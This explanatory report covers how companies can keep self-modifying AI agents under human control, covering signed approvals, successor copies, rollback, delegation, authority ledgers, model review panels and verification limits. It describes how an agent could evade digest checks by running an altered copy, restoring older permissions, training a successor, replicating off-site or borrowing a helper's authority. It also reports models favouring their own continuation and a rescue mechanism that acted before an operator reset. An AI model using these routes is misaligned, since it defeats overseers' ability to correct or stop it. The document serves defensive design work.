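Hossen asked two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, to prepare approval requests for four tasks. Each request contained a written summary and a short record of what the approval would cover. When the record had room for only one file, it always named the main file, even when Hossen had asked for a summary of all the files involved. In three of the four tasks, other files also determined the outcome. A signer could therefore read about several files but approve only one.

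The agents did better when the record could cover a set of files. In 59 of 62 cases, the record included every file that mattered, sometimes with many unnecessary ones. But two of Claude Code's records for a cloud deployment left out all 42 configuration files that defined it. Their summaries correctly mentioned the configuration tool, and the digests were correct for the files the records did cover, so neither would have alerted the signer to the omission. In 16 attempts at this task, the two agents produced five different sets of files.

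The agents' own warnings were no more useful. In another version of the experiment, Hossen told the agents to raise a flag if approving one file was not enough. They did so in 44 of 48 runs where it was not enough, but also in 15 of 16 runs where it was. These were models from the first half of 2026, and Codex ran with its reasoning turned off, so current systems may make fewer such errors. The errors also seem to have been unintentional. An agent could write a misleading summary on purpose to get an update approved, and the study did not test for that.

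If all five keyholders read the same summary, an error in it could mislead all of them, as the website misled the signers at Bybit. Three signatures may then be little better than one. A second summary from a different model would help to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. But both models would read the same files, and an agent that wrote those files could include text intended to mislead any model that reads them.

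Ordinary software should therefore produce the facts that don't require judgement, such as which files and permissions have changed, and show them beside the summary. At least one person should also examine the files and test results before seeing any summary. Under a plain three-of-five rule, that person's refusal would not block approval, because the other four could still supply three signatures. The company can prevent this by creating a separate review role, as TUF allows, and requiring the reviewer's signature as well as the other three. If the reviewer caught four out of five deceptions that fooled everyone else, the 1% risk in the earlier example would fall to 0.2%. A thief would also need the reviewer's key. If that key had the same independent 5% chance of being stolen as the others, the risk from stolen keys would fall from 0.12% to about 0.006%, and the total risk from 1.1% to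 about 0.2%.

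## Successors, copies and restored versions

Careful signing protects the coding agent's own files, but the agent could leave those files alone and copy, train or start another system to do its work. The premise of no substitute is that the agent cannot get the same result that way.

### Four kinds of substitute

Suppose the agent copies its harness to a new folder, deletes the rule that closes the payroll folder, and starts the copy. The original still matches its approved digest, so checking the original's files against the commitment won't detect the altered copy. To stop the copy, the company has to check every program that starts on the server and block any that lacks approval.

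What an agent must copy to replicate itself depends on where its model runs. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), a study of self-replication, explains that an agent with an open-weights model must copy the weights as well as the code. An agent with a closed model needs to copy only its software and configuration, because the model stays on the provider's servers. In that case, the credential for the provider's service may be the best thing to guard.

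A newly trained successor also leaves the original's digest unchanged, and it can be harder to recognise than a copy. In distillation, a new "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a "teacher". *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a test that looks for shared ancestry in two models' weights. On small models, the test perfectly separated fine-tuned and quantised descendants from independently trained models. But it classes a distilled student as unrelated to its teacher, because the student inherits none of the teacher's weights. The company therefore has to control who may train and start models, whether or not the results resemble the original.

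An old approved version still has a valid signature. If the agent restores last year's looser permissions file, a check that accepts any valid signature will miss the change, though a check against the current digest will catch it. The Update Framework's *Security* page calls this a rollback attack and advises never accepting files older than those already seen. Android phones typically enforce a similar rule with a protected version record, as the Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* explains.

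Without a version record, someone has to list every unsafe old version. NSA's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* (2023) warned that attackers could replace fully patched boot loaders with vulnerable older ones, because the older ones were missing from the revocation list. Microsoft offered a fix that makes a computer's firmware reject the old versions, but existing Windows installation media then stop working until someone updates them. A version record also blocks developers who want to undo a bad update, though they can get round this by signing the old files again under a higher version number.

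An agent may be able to use a helper without adding any files. Suppose the coding agent isn't allowed to deploy software, but a release agent on the same server is. If the coding agent asks the release agent to deploy an unreviewed program, both agents still match their approved digests. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, warn that a new subagent may use authority that the user never evaluated. They recommend giving the subagent less authority than its parent and limiting that authority to one subtask. These limits don't help if the helper got its permissions from someone other than the agent using it. In the example, the release agent would have to check whether the requester is allowed to deploy software.

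Zhang and Zhang also propose a fixed ceiling on each agent's authority, like the one in Qin and colleagues' gate, and a list of the changes after which a permission remains valid. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise requires a new decision about authority after a relevant change. But a ceiling on each agent's authority does not limit what several agents can do together.

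### Would a model build its own continuation?

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open-weights models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the weights or the model's goal. The statements expressed no preferences. They then asked each model whether to approve a copy of itself that would not improve performance. The original models approved 15% of the time, compared with 53% for the versions that identified with their weights. Those versions also approved copying an unrelated system more often, up from 0% to 29%, so much of the increase was not specific to copying themselves.

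Hao and Ho also report that models given control over a successor in written scenarios tended to choose options that made it their own continuation if their idea of "I" allowed for several instances. The models did not build anything, so this is evidence only about their inclinations.

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues proposed that an AI should, as it evolves, preserve its programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid corrections sent through the proper channels, and *recursively* corrigible if any agents it gives the AI a reason to create also have no such incentive. Hudson describes a way to build these goals, but the experiments used simple grid worlds and language model prompts, so for now a company would still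 need outside limits on what its agent can create.

### Equal digests, unequal authority

Zhu and Wang (2026) make the most detailed proposal for such limits in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*. They start by observing that a digest identifies files but not the right to use them. If the company installs the same agent on two servers, both installations have the same digest. One may have a budget for cloud computing, while the company may have retired the other after an incident. A program that checks only the digest cannot determine which installation sent a purchase request.

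Zhu and Wang therefore separate the agent's *body*, meaning its code and configuration, from a *generation*, which is one authorised lifetime of that body. A third record, the *allocation*, states what the generation may do and spend. In simplified form, the identifier of a generation g is

ID(g) = H(grant, sequence number, parent, ancestors, manifest digest).

The sequence number never repeats, so reinstalling the same files produces a new identifier. The manifest in Zhu and Wang's prototype covers the code, skills, model choice and memory policy, among other things. It does not cover the memory's contents, so the agent's behaviour can still drift within a generation.

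### How 100 units become 200

In Zhu and Wang's main example, an agent may make certain payments, spend up to 100 units and run one copy at a time. It produces two candidate successors, each with harmless changes to its code. A reviewer compares each candidate with the parent's limits, finds that it stays within them, and lets it inherit the parent's permissions. Together, the two successors can now spend up to 200 units and run two copies at once.

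Neither approval broke the rule, because the rule applied to one successor at a time. If every agent split in two under the same rule, ten rounds would produce 1,024 agents with a combined budget of 102,400 units. Permissions can also combine. If one child kept the right to read sensitive data and the other kept the right to send messages outside the company, together they could leak data that neither could leak alone.

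Zhu and Wang's protocol treats authority as something that successors divide. Let B be the original grant, c the total that all generations have spent so far, and bᵍ the amount that an active generation g may still spend. At every moment,

c + Σ bᵍ ≤ B,

where the sum runs over all active generations. If the parent has spent 25 of its 100 units before it splits, the children have 75 to share, perhaps 40 for one and 35 for the other. A separate ceiling limits the authority that all active generations hold at any time, even if someone later issues a new grant.

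### Replacement, forking, revocation and rollback

A ledger outside the agents' control records every generation and its allocation. Each protected action, such as a payment, must go through a *broker*, a program that checks the ledger before allowing it. The ledger and the broker are both part of the trusted base.

Replacing an agent takes four steps:

1. Someone proposes a new version, which has no authority yet.
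2. An approver whom the proposer does not control certifies it.
3. The ledger reserves the old version's unspent authority for the new one, and the old version can start no further protected actions.
4. In a single transaction, the ledger retires the old version and activates the new one.

The single transaction matters because a crash between two separate steps could leave both versions active, or neither. In one of Zhu and Wang's tests, the old version had used 90 tokens of a 100-token budget, and its replacement could use only the remaining 10.

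A fork retires the parent and activates two or more children in one transaction. A company that wants its agent to continue with a helper therefore has to make one of the children the agent's continuation. In the prototype, two active generations cannot hold the same permission, so two identical coding agents would need narrower permissions, perhaps for different repositories.

The conservation proof follows from these rules. Each fork replaces one allocation with several whose total is no larger, and the parent loses its authority at the same moment. The same is true of every later fork, so a family tree of any depth can never hold more in total than its first member had.

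Each generation carries a mark from every ancestor. When an ancestor is revoked, the ledger adds its mark to a permanent list, and brokers refuse any generation that carries a listed mark. Withdrawing a signing key might miss some descendants, such as a grandchild that was offline at the time, but the list stops that grandchild at its next protected action. Ordinary retirement of a version does not list its mark, so its successors can continue operating. To reuse software from a revoked line, the company needs a new grant from an independent source, and no other generation in that population may be active.

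Rollback restores the old files as a new generation, which needs fresh approval and receives only what remains of the budget. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows the danger of restoring old authority along with old files. In its example, an employee obtains a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After the agent uses the approval, the employee restores the agent to its earlier state and has it delete another customer's data with the same approval. Both attempts at reuse succeeded when the server checked only the signature, but the server rejected every attempt when it kept a record of used approvals.

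### Testing the protocol

Zhu and Wang wrote 32 test decisions, 14 that the protocol should allow and 18 that it should deny. Twenty-four of them apply four kinds of change to six parts of an agent, such as its code or its choice of model. The other eight cover whole families of agents, with cases such as copied budgets, revoked ancestors and restored versions. Zhu and Wang ran every decision twice, once as a direct command and once as a message in a queue, and all 64 results were correct.

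They also altered 28 of the resulting records, for example by giving a restored version its old identity, and recalculated the surrounding hashes so that the records looked intact. A separately written checker rejected all 28 and accepted the 64 originals. In another test, they stopped the program at 16 points during a replacement, and exactly one version was active after every restart.

Zhu and Wang compared the protocol with simplified versions of other rules:

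| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Allow anything from a session that is still live | 14 |
| Deny any version whose digest has changed | 18 |
| Compare each successor separately with its parent's limits | 29 |
| Revoke permissions along chains of delegation | 23 |
| Full protocol | 32 |

The rule that denies every changed digest resembles a code commitment with nobody available to sign changes. It stopped all 18 violations but also blocked all 14 legitimate changes. Human signers could approve the legitimate changes, but if they reviewed one successor at a time, they might miss the same three violations that the rule comparing each successor with its parent missed. A signer therefore needs to see the whole family's allocations alongside the proposed change.

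Zhu and Wang wrote both the protocol and the test decisions, so the perfect score is weak evidence about situations they did not think of. They also wrote adapters for two public systems. One was OurArk, which Zhao and Zhao built for personal agents (*Code Is the Body*, 2026). These agents can propose changes to their own code and serve as the source for descendants. A person decides whether to accept each change, and descendants do not inherit memories or credentials.

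OurArk rewrites names and file paths when it creates a descendant. In Zhu and Wang's test, 162 of 176 inherited files changed, so comparing digests could not have shown whether a change was only a new name or added an ability. After Zhu and Wang restarted the descendant and transferred authority to it, the broker allowed an action by the descendant and rejected the same action by its parent.

The other system was the Darwin Gödel Machine. The adapter used that system's editing tool to make one prepared change, and the transfer of authority worked again. Zhu and Wang did not run the full evolution loop, so the test does not show how the protocol would perform with an agent that kept rewriting itself. Each adapter also gave correct results on the original 32 decisions, but was tested with only one descendant or edited version.

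### What the protocol leaves to others

The prototype does not implement public-key signatures. It checks that the proposer and approver belong to different declared sources of control, but it does not verify the identity of the person or program sending an approval. The proofs assume that this identity is verified by other means. A company would have to add the signing keys. It would also have to specify a human approver, because the protocol requires only that the approver be independent of the proposer. The protocol does not check whether the approver's assessment was right.

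The guarantees cover only actions that pass through registered brokers. If the company puts a broker in front of its payment system but not its email system, an unapproved successor can still send email. The protocol also requires every generation to have a single parent, so it cannot handle a model made by merging two others.

A copy on someone else's computer is the clearest example of a system this barrier cannot control. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The company's brokers can deny such a replica access to company systems, but they cannot stop it from running elsewhere. To prevent a replica from escaping, the company would have to keep the agent from reading the weights and restrict its outgoing connections. If the copy uses a closed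 model, the provider can also cut off its access.

Once a copy is outside the company, the company may not be able to inspect its files. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only the suspect model's answers and checks whether they match the original's more often than an unrelated model's would. This could help investigators trace a copy but would not shut it down. If the developers have published the weights, anyone can alter them on their own computer without asking for a signature.

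### Which cases are self-modification?

Suppose a developer asks a different AI to edit the coding agent's harness. The coding agent has not modified itself, but the usual check still blocks the new version until an authorised person signs it. If a stranger makes the same request for a downloaded copy, the company's check never runs.

| Case | Self-modification? | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes an altered copy that takes over its work | Yes, in effect | A check on every program that starts |
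| The agent makes a copy that runs beside it | No, this is replication | The same check, and a shared budget |
| The agent trains a successor | No, though the effect may be the same | Control over training and launching models |
| The agent restores its own old version | Yes | A version record and fresh approval |
| The agent uses a helper with wider permissions | No, this is delegation | A check on the permissions of whoever is asking |
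| A copy runs on someone else's machine | Only if it alters itself there | Protection of weights and credentials before it escapes |
| A different AI edits the agent at a developer's request | No | The ordinary digest and signature check |

The last case is less clear if the coding agent suggested the edit. The agent would then have helped cause its own modification, even though another AI wrote the code and the change passed the authority test.

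## What is lost when only humans may approve changes, and the alternatives

### Delay, lock-in and power

A check that refuses every unsigned version also refuses good ones. If the coding agent finds a fault in its own harness at night, the check blocks the corrected file as it would a malicious one. The faulty version stays in place until enough keyholders have woken up, read the change and signed it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that people and machines would be hard to combine safely because machines work so much faster.

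Stopping the agent needs no signature, though, and a few hours' pause is usually just a nuisance for a coding agent. A system flying an aircraft cannot simply stop, so Critch and Krueger call for shutdown methods that hand control safely to people or to another system. The company could also sign an emergency version in advance, perhaps one that can read files but not change them. It would have to re-sign that version with each release, because the version record that blocks old files would otherwise block it too.

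A code commitment can also keep a bad version in place. Critch and Krueger use "reimplementation security" to mean measures, such as disguising a powerful AI system's code, that stop people from altering the system in unsafe ways. They warn that an AI system that resisted correction could use the same measures against all humans. A code commitment carries this danger because the hardware accepts only code signed with the right keys. If the agent obtained the root keys, or if a fire destroyed the developers' only copies, the server would reject even the developers' repairs.

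The company therefore needs a way to recover that does not depend on the keys in daily use. It can store spare root keys offline in several places, choose servers that let the owner replace the trusted key by hand, and rehearse a full reinstallation. Anyone who can replace the key by hand can also install an unapproved version, so the machine room needs as much protection as the keys.

Signing authority also gives a few people power over everyone who relies on the system. The signers decide what it will refuse to do and whose complaints lead to a change, and they can withhold a repair to get something in return. Critch and Krueger see a similar danger in control over shutdown, because someone who can switch off a system that society depends on can threaten to do so. They would give such control only to secure and trustworthy institutions, and would make it revocable. They also suggest sharing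 control, so that two rival institutes, for example, might each have some control over how the other uses a risky technology.

Shared control can make an agent useless if the parties keep stopping it. Suppose any one of five parties can stop the agent, and each independently has a 2% chance of doing so needlessly each month. The chance of at least one needless stop in a month is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With 50 parties, it is 64%. A small group of keyholders could reasonably let any member stop the agent but require several to approve a change. Customers would still have no say unless the company or a law gave some of the keys to their representatives.

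### Twenty signers

The cost that grows fastest is the reviewers' time. Suppose a company has 20 signers, who each review for six hours a day and need 30 minutes per change. Together they can approve

20 × 6 × 2 = 240 changes a day,

or 80 if every change needs three signatures. If 300 changes arrive each day and each needs only one signature, the backlog grows by 60 a day. After 30 working days it has reached 1,800, and a new change waits seven and a half days. If 2,400 changes arrive each day and the company insists on clearing them all, each one gets three minutes.

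*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes Hope, a real agent that talks with the public and has been rewriting its own software since February 2026. Hope made 1,522 recorded attempts to edit itself in 161 days, or about 9.5 a day. One person could review that many in under five hours a day, and 20 signers could handle about 25 such agents. Human approval is therefore feasible for a few self-modifying agents but not for hundreds.

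The company can reduce the load by requiring signatures only for files in the manifest. The coding agent may write thousands of lines a day for customers without changing itself. Limiting signatures this way would help less at a laboratory where AI writes most of the code, because much of that code goes into the training, testing and harnesses of its next AI systems.

The delay also has a benefit, since a ceiling of 240 changes a day limits how fast an AI can modify itself. But competitors without signers face no such limit, and a company that is falling behind may be tempted to raise its ceiling by having signers review changes less carefully.

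### How much a machine may revise

There are several arrangements between signing every change and signing none. Tan (2026), in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, provides a scale for ordering them, based on the difference between carrying out a decision and having the authority to change how the system makes it. A learned model may choose, thousands of times a second, which data a server keeps in fast memory. If only engineers can retrain or replace that model, it has no revision authority. Above that, Tan distinguishes three grades:

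- *Self-tuning*: an AI changes settings that the existing program offers.
- *Self-rewriting*: an AI replaces parts of the program but keeps the overall design.
- *Self-architecting*: an AI changes the design itself, which can include the procedure for verifying changes.

Each grade has a weak form, in which a person or a schedule triggers the change, and a strong form, in which the AI also works out when a change is needed. Tan calls a system "AI-native" only if it reaches strong self-rewriting, every change passes a verification procedure, a verified version without AI is available as a fallback, and people keep control of the system's purpose.

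The scale measures how deep a change goes into the design, not how dangerous it is. Tan developed it for software such as databases and counts a model's trained weights as settings. By that standard, Irregular's agent was only tuning itself when it retrained its own model, although such retraining can make a model stop refusing certain requests.

### Approving a range in advance

Medical regulators already deal with products that keep changing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. To change the device, the maker generally has to file again. This process suits AI software poorly, so in 2019 the FDA proposed the *predetermined change control plan*.

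In such a plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effect they will have (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each. The guidance also sets out when a change still needs a new application (Mondaq, *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*). The FDA finalised the guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

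A company could apply the same idea to its coding agent by signing a range of settings instead of a single version. Suppose the developers allow the agent one to five attempts at a failed test, with a time limit of 10 to 60 seconds per attempt. If the limit is set in whole seconds, there are 5 × 51 = 255 combinations, few enough to test every one before signing. The agent can then adjust both settings freely, while a checker it cannot edit rejects anything outside the range.

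However, ten settings with ten values each have ten billion combinations, so the developers could test only a sample, and some untested combination might behave badly even if each setting looked harmless alone. Tan also describes how a self-tuning system gets worse without warning if conditions change so much that no permitted setting works well, because the system cannot check whether the permitted range is still right.

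Most makers of AI devices had no such plan in a study covering 2023 to 2025 by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. One possible reason is that a plan requires the maker to foresee its own changes, which is easier for routine retraining than for a redesign.

### Admission by test

Ranges work for numbers but not for free text, such as the notes in the coding agent's memory. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let agents write their own rules of behaviour and used an automatic gate to decide which to keep. The agents could not edit the gate, the recorded test cases or the program that scored their work.

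After a failure, the agent wrote a rule meant to prevent a repeat, and the rule took effect provisionally. The gate then replayed up to three recorded failures and up to two *protected* cases, in which the agent had previously done something well. Let Δⱼ(s) be the change in score j on case s, with scores running from 0 to 1. The gate kept the rule if

Δ_target(s) ≥ 0.05 for at least one failure s, and
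Δⱼ(s) > −0.05 for every score j and every replayed case s.

In other words, the rule had to fix something without noticeably damaging anything else that the gate replayed.

Tayebati and colleagues ran 16 comparisons, using four models on four sets of tasks. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate kept 1,244. Of the 383 it rejected after a replay, 211 (55%) had improved the case that prompted them but made something else worse. A reviewer who checked only whether that case had improved would have approved all 211.

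The effect on performance is less certain. Agents with the system scored higher in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. Their work cost 1.72 times as much and took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long. No test had agents keep every rule they wrote, so it is unclear how much the gate itself contributed.

Rules that pass the gate individually can still do harm together. In one comparison, the agent went from 0.017 ahead of the version without the system in the first quarter of the tasks to 0.016 behind it in the last. Over the same period, the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, all of which had passed the gate. When replay was impossible, the gate instead checked the next three sessions for the same failure. This weaker test rejected nothing in the four comparisons that relied on it entirely.

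*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* gives a formula for how much testing a stronger guarantee would take. Suppose an agent proposes up to K changes in each of T rounds, and the gate tests every change in a round on m fresh tasks that played no part in its design. With probability at least 1 − δ, no change is worse than it looks by more than

√(2 ln(KT/δ) / m).

For one change a day over 100 days and δ = 0.05, the gate would need about 6,100 fresh tasks per change to guarantee that a measured gain of five percentage points was real. The formula is conservative, so fewer tasks would often be enough, but five replays are far too few for such a guarantee. Even with 6,100 tasks, the guarantee would cover only average performance on tasks like those in the test.

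For the coding agent, a gate like this could screen notes that no one has time to sign. Using it would mean relaxing the requirement that nothing runs without approval, because each note takes effect during its trial. Tayebati and colleagues also assume that the agent does not try to get around the gate. A hostile agent could write a rule that causes harm none of the scores measure.

### Review by other models

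Ouroboros, the system behind Hope, goes further and lets an agent rewrite its own program code. The agent chooses what to change, often after a user's complaint, and finishing one improvement can trigger the next. Each change then goes through these steps:

1. Ordinary software runs fixed checks and takes a fingerprint of the exact change.
2. A panel of AI models reviews the change against a written constitution. If too few reviewers respond, the change cannot count as approved.
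3. The software takes the fingerprint again. If anything has changed during the review, it rejects the change.

This is close to a code commitment with AI models in place of human signers. People keep control in other ways. The agent cannot delete the constitution's core principles, including the operators' right to stop, roll back or replace the agent at any time. A separate supervisor program handles the emergency stop before the agent sees the command, and the agent cannot raise its own spending limit with its ordinary tools. The owner also chooses among three modes: the strictest blocks all edits to the agent's own code, the middle one protects the files that govern the agent, and the loosest allows edits even to those files if the edits pass review.

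Hope made 1,085 changes to itself in the 161 days, and the reviewers recently blocked 63.5% of its attempts. They evidently do not approve everything, but the figure does not show whether they blocked the right changes. It is also hard to reconcile with the totals. If each of the 1,085 changes came from one of the 1,522 recorded attempts, reviewers blocked only about 29% over the whole period. Either they have become much stricter or the two counts cover different things.

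Razzhigaev and colleagues also tested Ouroboros on standard benchmarks, with self-modification switched off. It scored 86.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, against 83.8% for the best rival, which used a different model. When both systems used the same model, Ouroboros did better on a test of learning from one task to the next and about equally well on software repair and general research questions. A harness that has rewritten itself can therefore compete with the best, but the tests don't show how much the rewriting helped because they did not include Ouroboros as it was before it began rewriting itself.

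Razzhigaev and colleagues report that the agent Hope has never resisted a shutdown. But in one incident, nearly all of its unsaved work was deleted, and a rescue mechanism built earlier took effect before the operator reset the system. The mechanism did no harm that time, but similar code could preserve a change that the operator wanted to remove. Razzhigaev and colleagues conclude that the power to halt or replace the agent must stay outside the part that evolves.

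They also acknowledge that AI reviewers can share blind spots with the agent. One deception might then fool the whole panel, as one fooled the signers at Bybit. AI review looks most useful as a filter before human approval. If it had blocked 63.5% of Hope's attempts throughout, people would have had to read only three or four changes a day.

### Proof before change

Tests and reviewers can miss a fault, but a valid proof rules one out as long as its assumptions are true. The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, takes this idea to its limit. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and the reward it should maximise. One part of the program works on the task while another searches for proofs. The program rewrites itself only after proving that

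expected reward if it switches now > expected reward if it keeps searching.

The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the program might find later, so a rewrite that passes this test is worth adopting at once. It may replace any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

Nobody approves individual changes, but someone has to write the axioms and define the reward. If the reward leaves out customers' privacy, a rewrite that sells their data could pass the test. The axioms also have to describe the world accurately. For a coding agent, that includes how users and other programs will react. Most useful changes to such an agent probably help on average without being provably better, so a machine that required proof might never change.

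A more modest approach would require proof of one narrow property, such as that a new harness never opens the payroll folder. A broader question is whether a checker could automatically determine the safety of any proposed version.

### A limit on every general checker

Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no checker can do this for every program. A property is *behavioural* if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, not on how its code is written, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. For any non-trivial behavioural property, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

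An example shows why. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether a program will ever output the command to delete the customer database. Take any program M and any input w, and build a new program N that does two things:

1. Run M on w.
2. If M finishes, output the delete command.

N outputs the command if and only if M finishes on w, so the checker's verdict on N would reveal whether M finishes on w, for any M and w. This is the *halting problem*. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure solves it in every case, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

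The general proof works the same way. Suppose a program that never outputs anything has the property in question, and g is a program that lacks it. If N runs M on w and then behaves like g, N has the property exactly when M never finishes. If the program that never outputs anything lacks the property, the proof uses a g that has it instead.

The theorem still allows useful checkers, which can be right about many programs and reject any they cannot settle. It does not affect digest comparison, because a digest depends on the file and not on the program's behaviour. Nor is it a reason to prefer human signers to machines, since people have no known method that works for every program either. Human signers should also refuse any change they cannot understand.

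Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the theorem to systems that change themselves. Let Φ be the rule by which a system produces its next version, so that program x becomes Φ(x). Gumbau Mezquita considers the programs for which

x is safe if and only if Φ(x) is safe.

Under certain conditions, including that the modification Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, no procedure can always tell whether a program's next version will have the same safety status as the current one. The proof uses Rice's theorem.

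Gumbau Mezquita then makes the stronger claim that even if the current version is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. On this view, lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. That does not follow from the theorem, as the paper's own example shows. In the example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and Φ deletes everything except the answer to input 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe can correctly predict that safety will be lost. The only hard part is finding out whether the current version is safe, which the claim already assumes is known.

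The conclusion does hold for some other rules of change. Suppose the current version answers every input with the text of some program e, and the next version runs e to the end before giving any answer. The current version is plainly safe by the same definition, but the next one is safe only if e eventually finishes, so deciding whether it is safe again requires solving the halting problem. The extension therefore shows that no method can verify every possible self-modification in advance, but not that a system has to stop changing to remain verifiable.

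### Changes that can still be verified

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the impossibility result may not apply if a system can make only a small, fixed set of changes. The 255 combinations of attempts and time limits are one such set, because the developers can run their tests on every one.

A single proof can also cover a whole class of changes. Suppose the agent's permissions are a list of folders it may open, and everything else is closed. If A is the current list and B is a new one, then

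if B ⊆ A and the payroll folder is not in A, it is not in B.

Any change that only removes folders from the list therefore keeps payroll closed, however many such changes the agent makes. The proof assumes that the list contains only permissions, because deleting a prohibition could open a folder.

A third approach is Tegmark and Omohundro's proof-carrying code. Rice's theorem does not rule it out, because the checker can reject any change that comes without a proof, so it doesn't have to decide every case. Gumbau Mezquita points out that the agent loses safe changes whose proofs are too long or complex to check.

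Ordinary testing remains weaker than any of these. Gumbau Mezquita shows that for any finite set of tests fixed in advance, there is a system that passes every test at every stage and misbehaves on other inputs. The construction depends on knowing the tests, because it gives right answers only on the tested inputs. Fresh, secret tasks make such a system much harder to build, though they can still miss rare faults.

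Verification also takes time, and a system that keeps running in the meantime acts before the result is known. A code commitment prevents this by keeping the new version off until someone approves it.

### Matching the approval to the part

The table orders these arrangements by how much the machine may revise without a person's approval. The grades are approximate, because Tan did not design the scale for AI agents.

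| Arrangement | Who decides on a change | Basis for the decision | Grade on Tan's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human signature on every version | Authorised people | Their review of that version | None |
| Range approved in advance | People, once for the whole range | Agreed limits and tests | Self-tuning, if the machine makes the changes |
| Self-Healing Harness | An automatic gate | Replayed cases or later sessions | Self-tuning |
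| Ouroboros | A panel of models, within limits set by the owner | Review of the exact change | Self-rewriting |
| Gödel machine | The machine's own proof checker | Proof of higher expected reward | Self-architecting |

A company could use different arrangements for different parts of the agent. It could keep requiring human signatures for changes to the weights, because nobody can read the weights and tests can miss rare behaviour. For harness code, a panel of models could reject poor changes before people review the rest. The agent could adjust minor settings within a signed range, and a gate could screen its notes. As in the design that freezes permissions and lets the agent learn, any increase in the agent's authority would still need a signature.

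If ranges and gates dealt with nine out of ten changes, the 20 signers could keep up with 2,400 changes a day while reading only 240. A program would have to sort the changes, and no human would see any change it wrongly placed within a range. The sorting program therefore belongs in the trusted base, and people should sign every change to it, to the gates and to the ranges.
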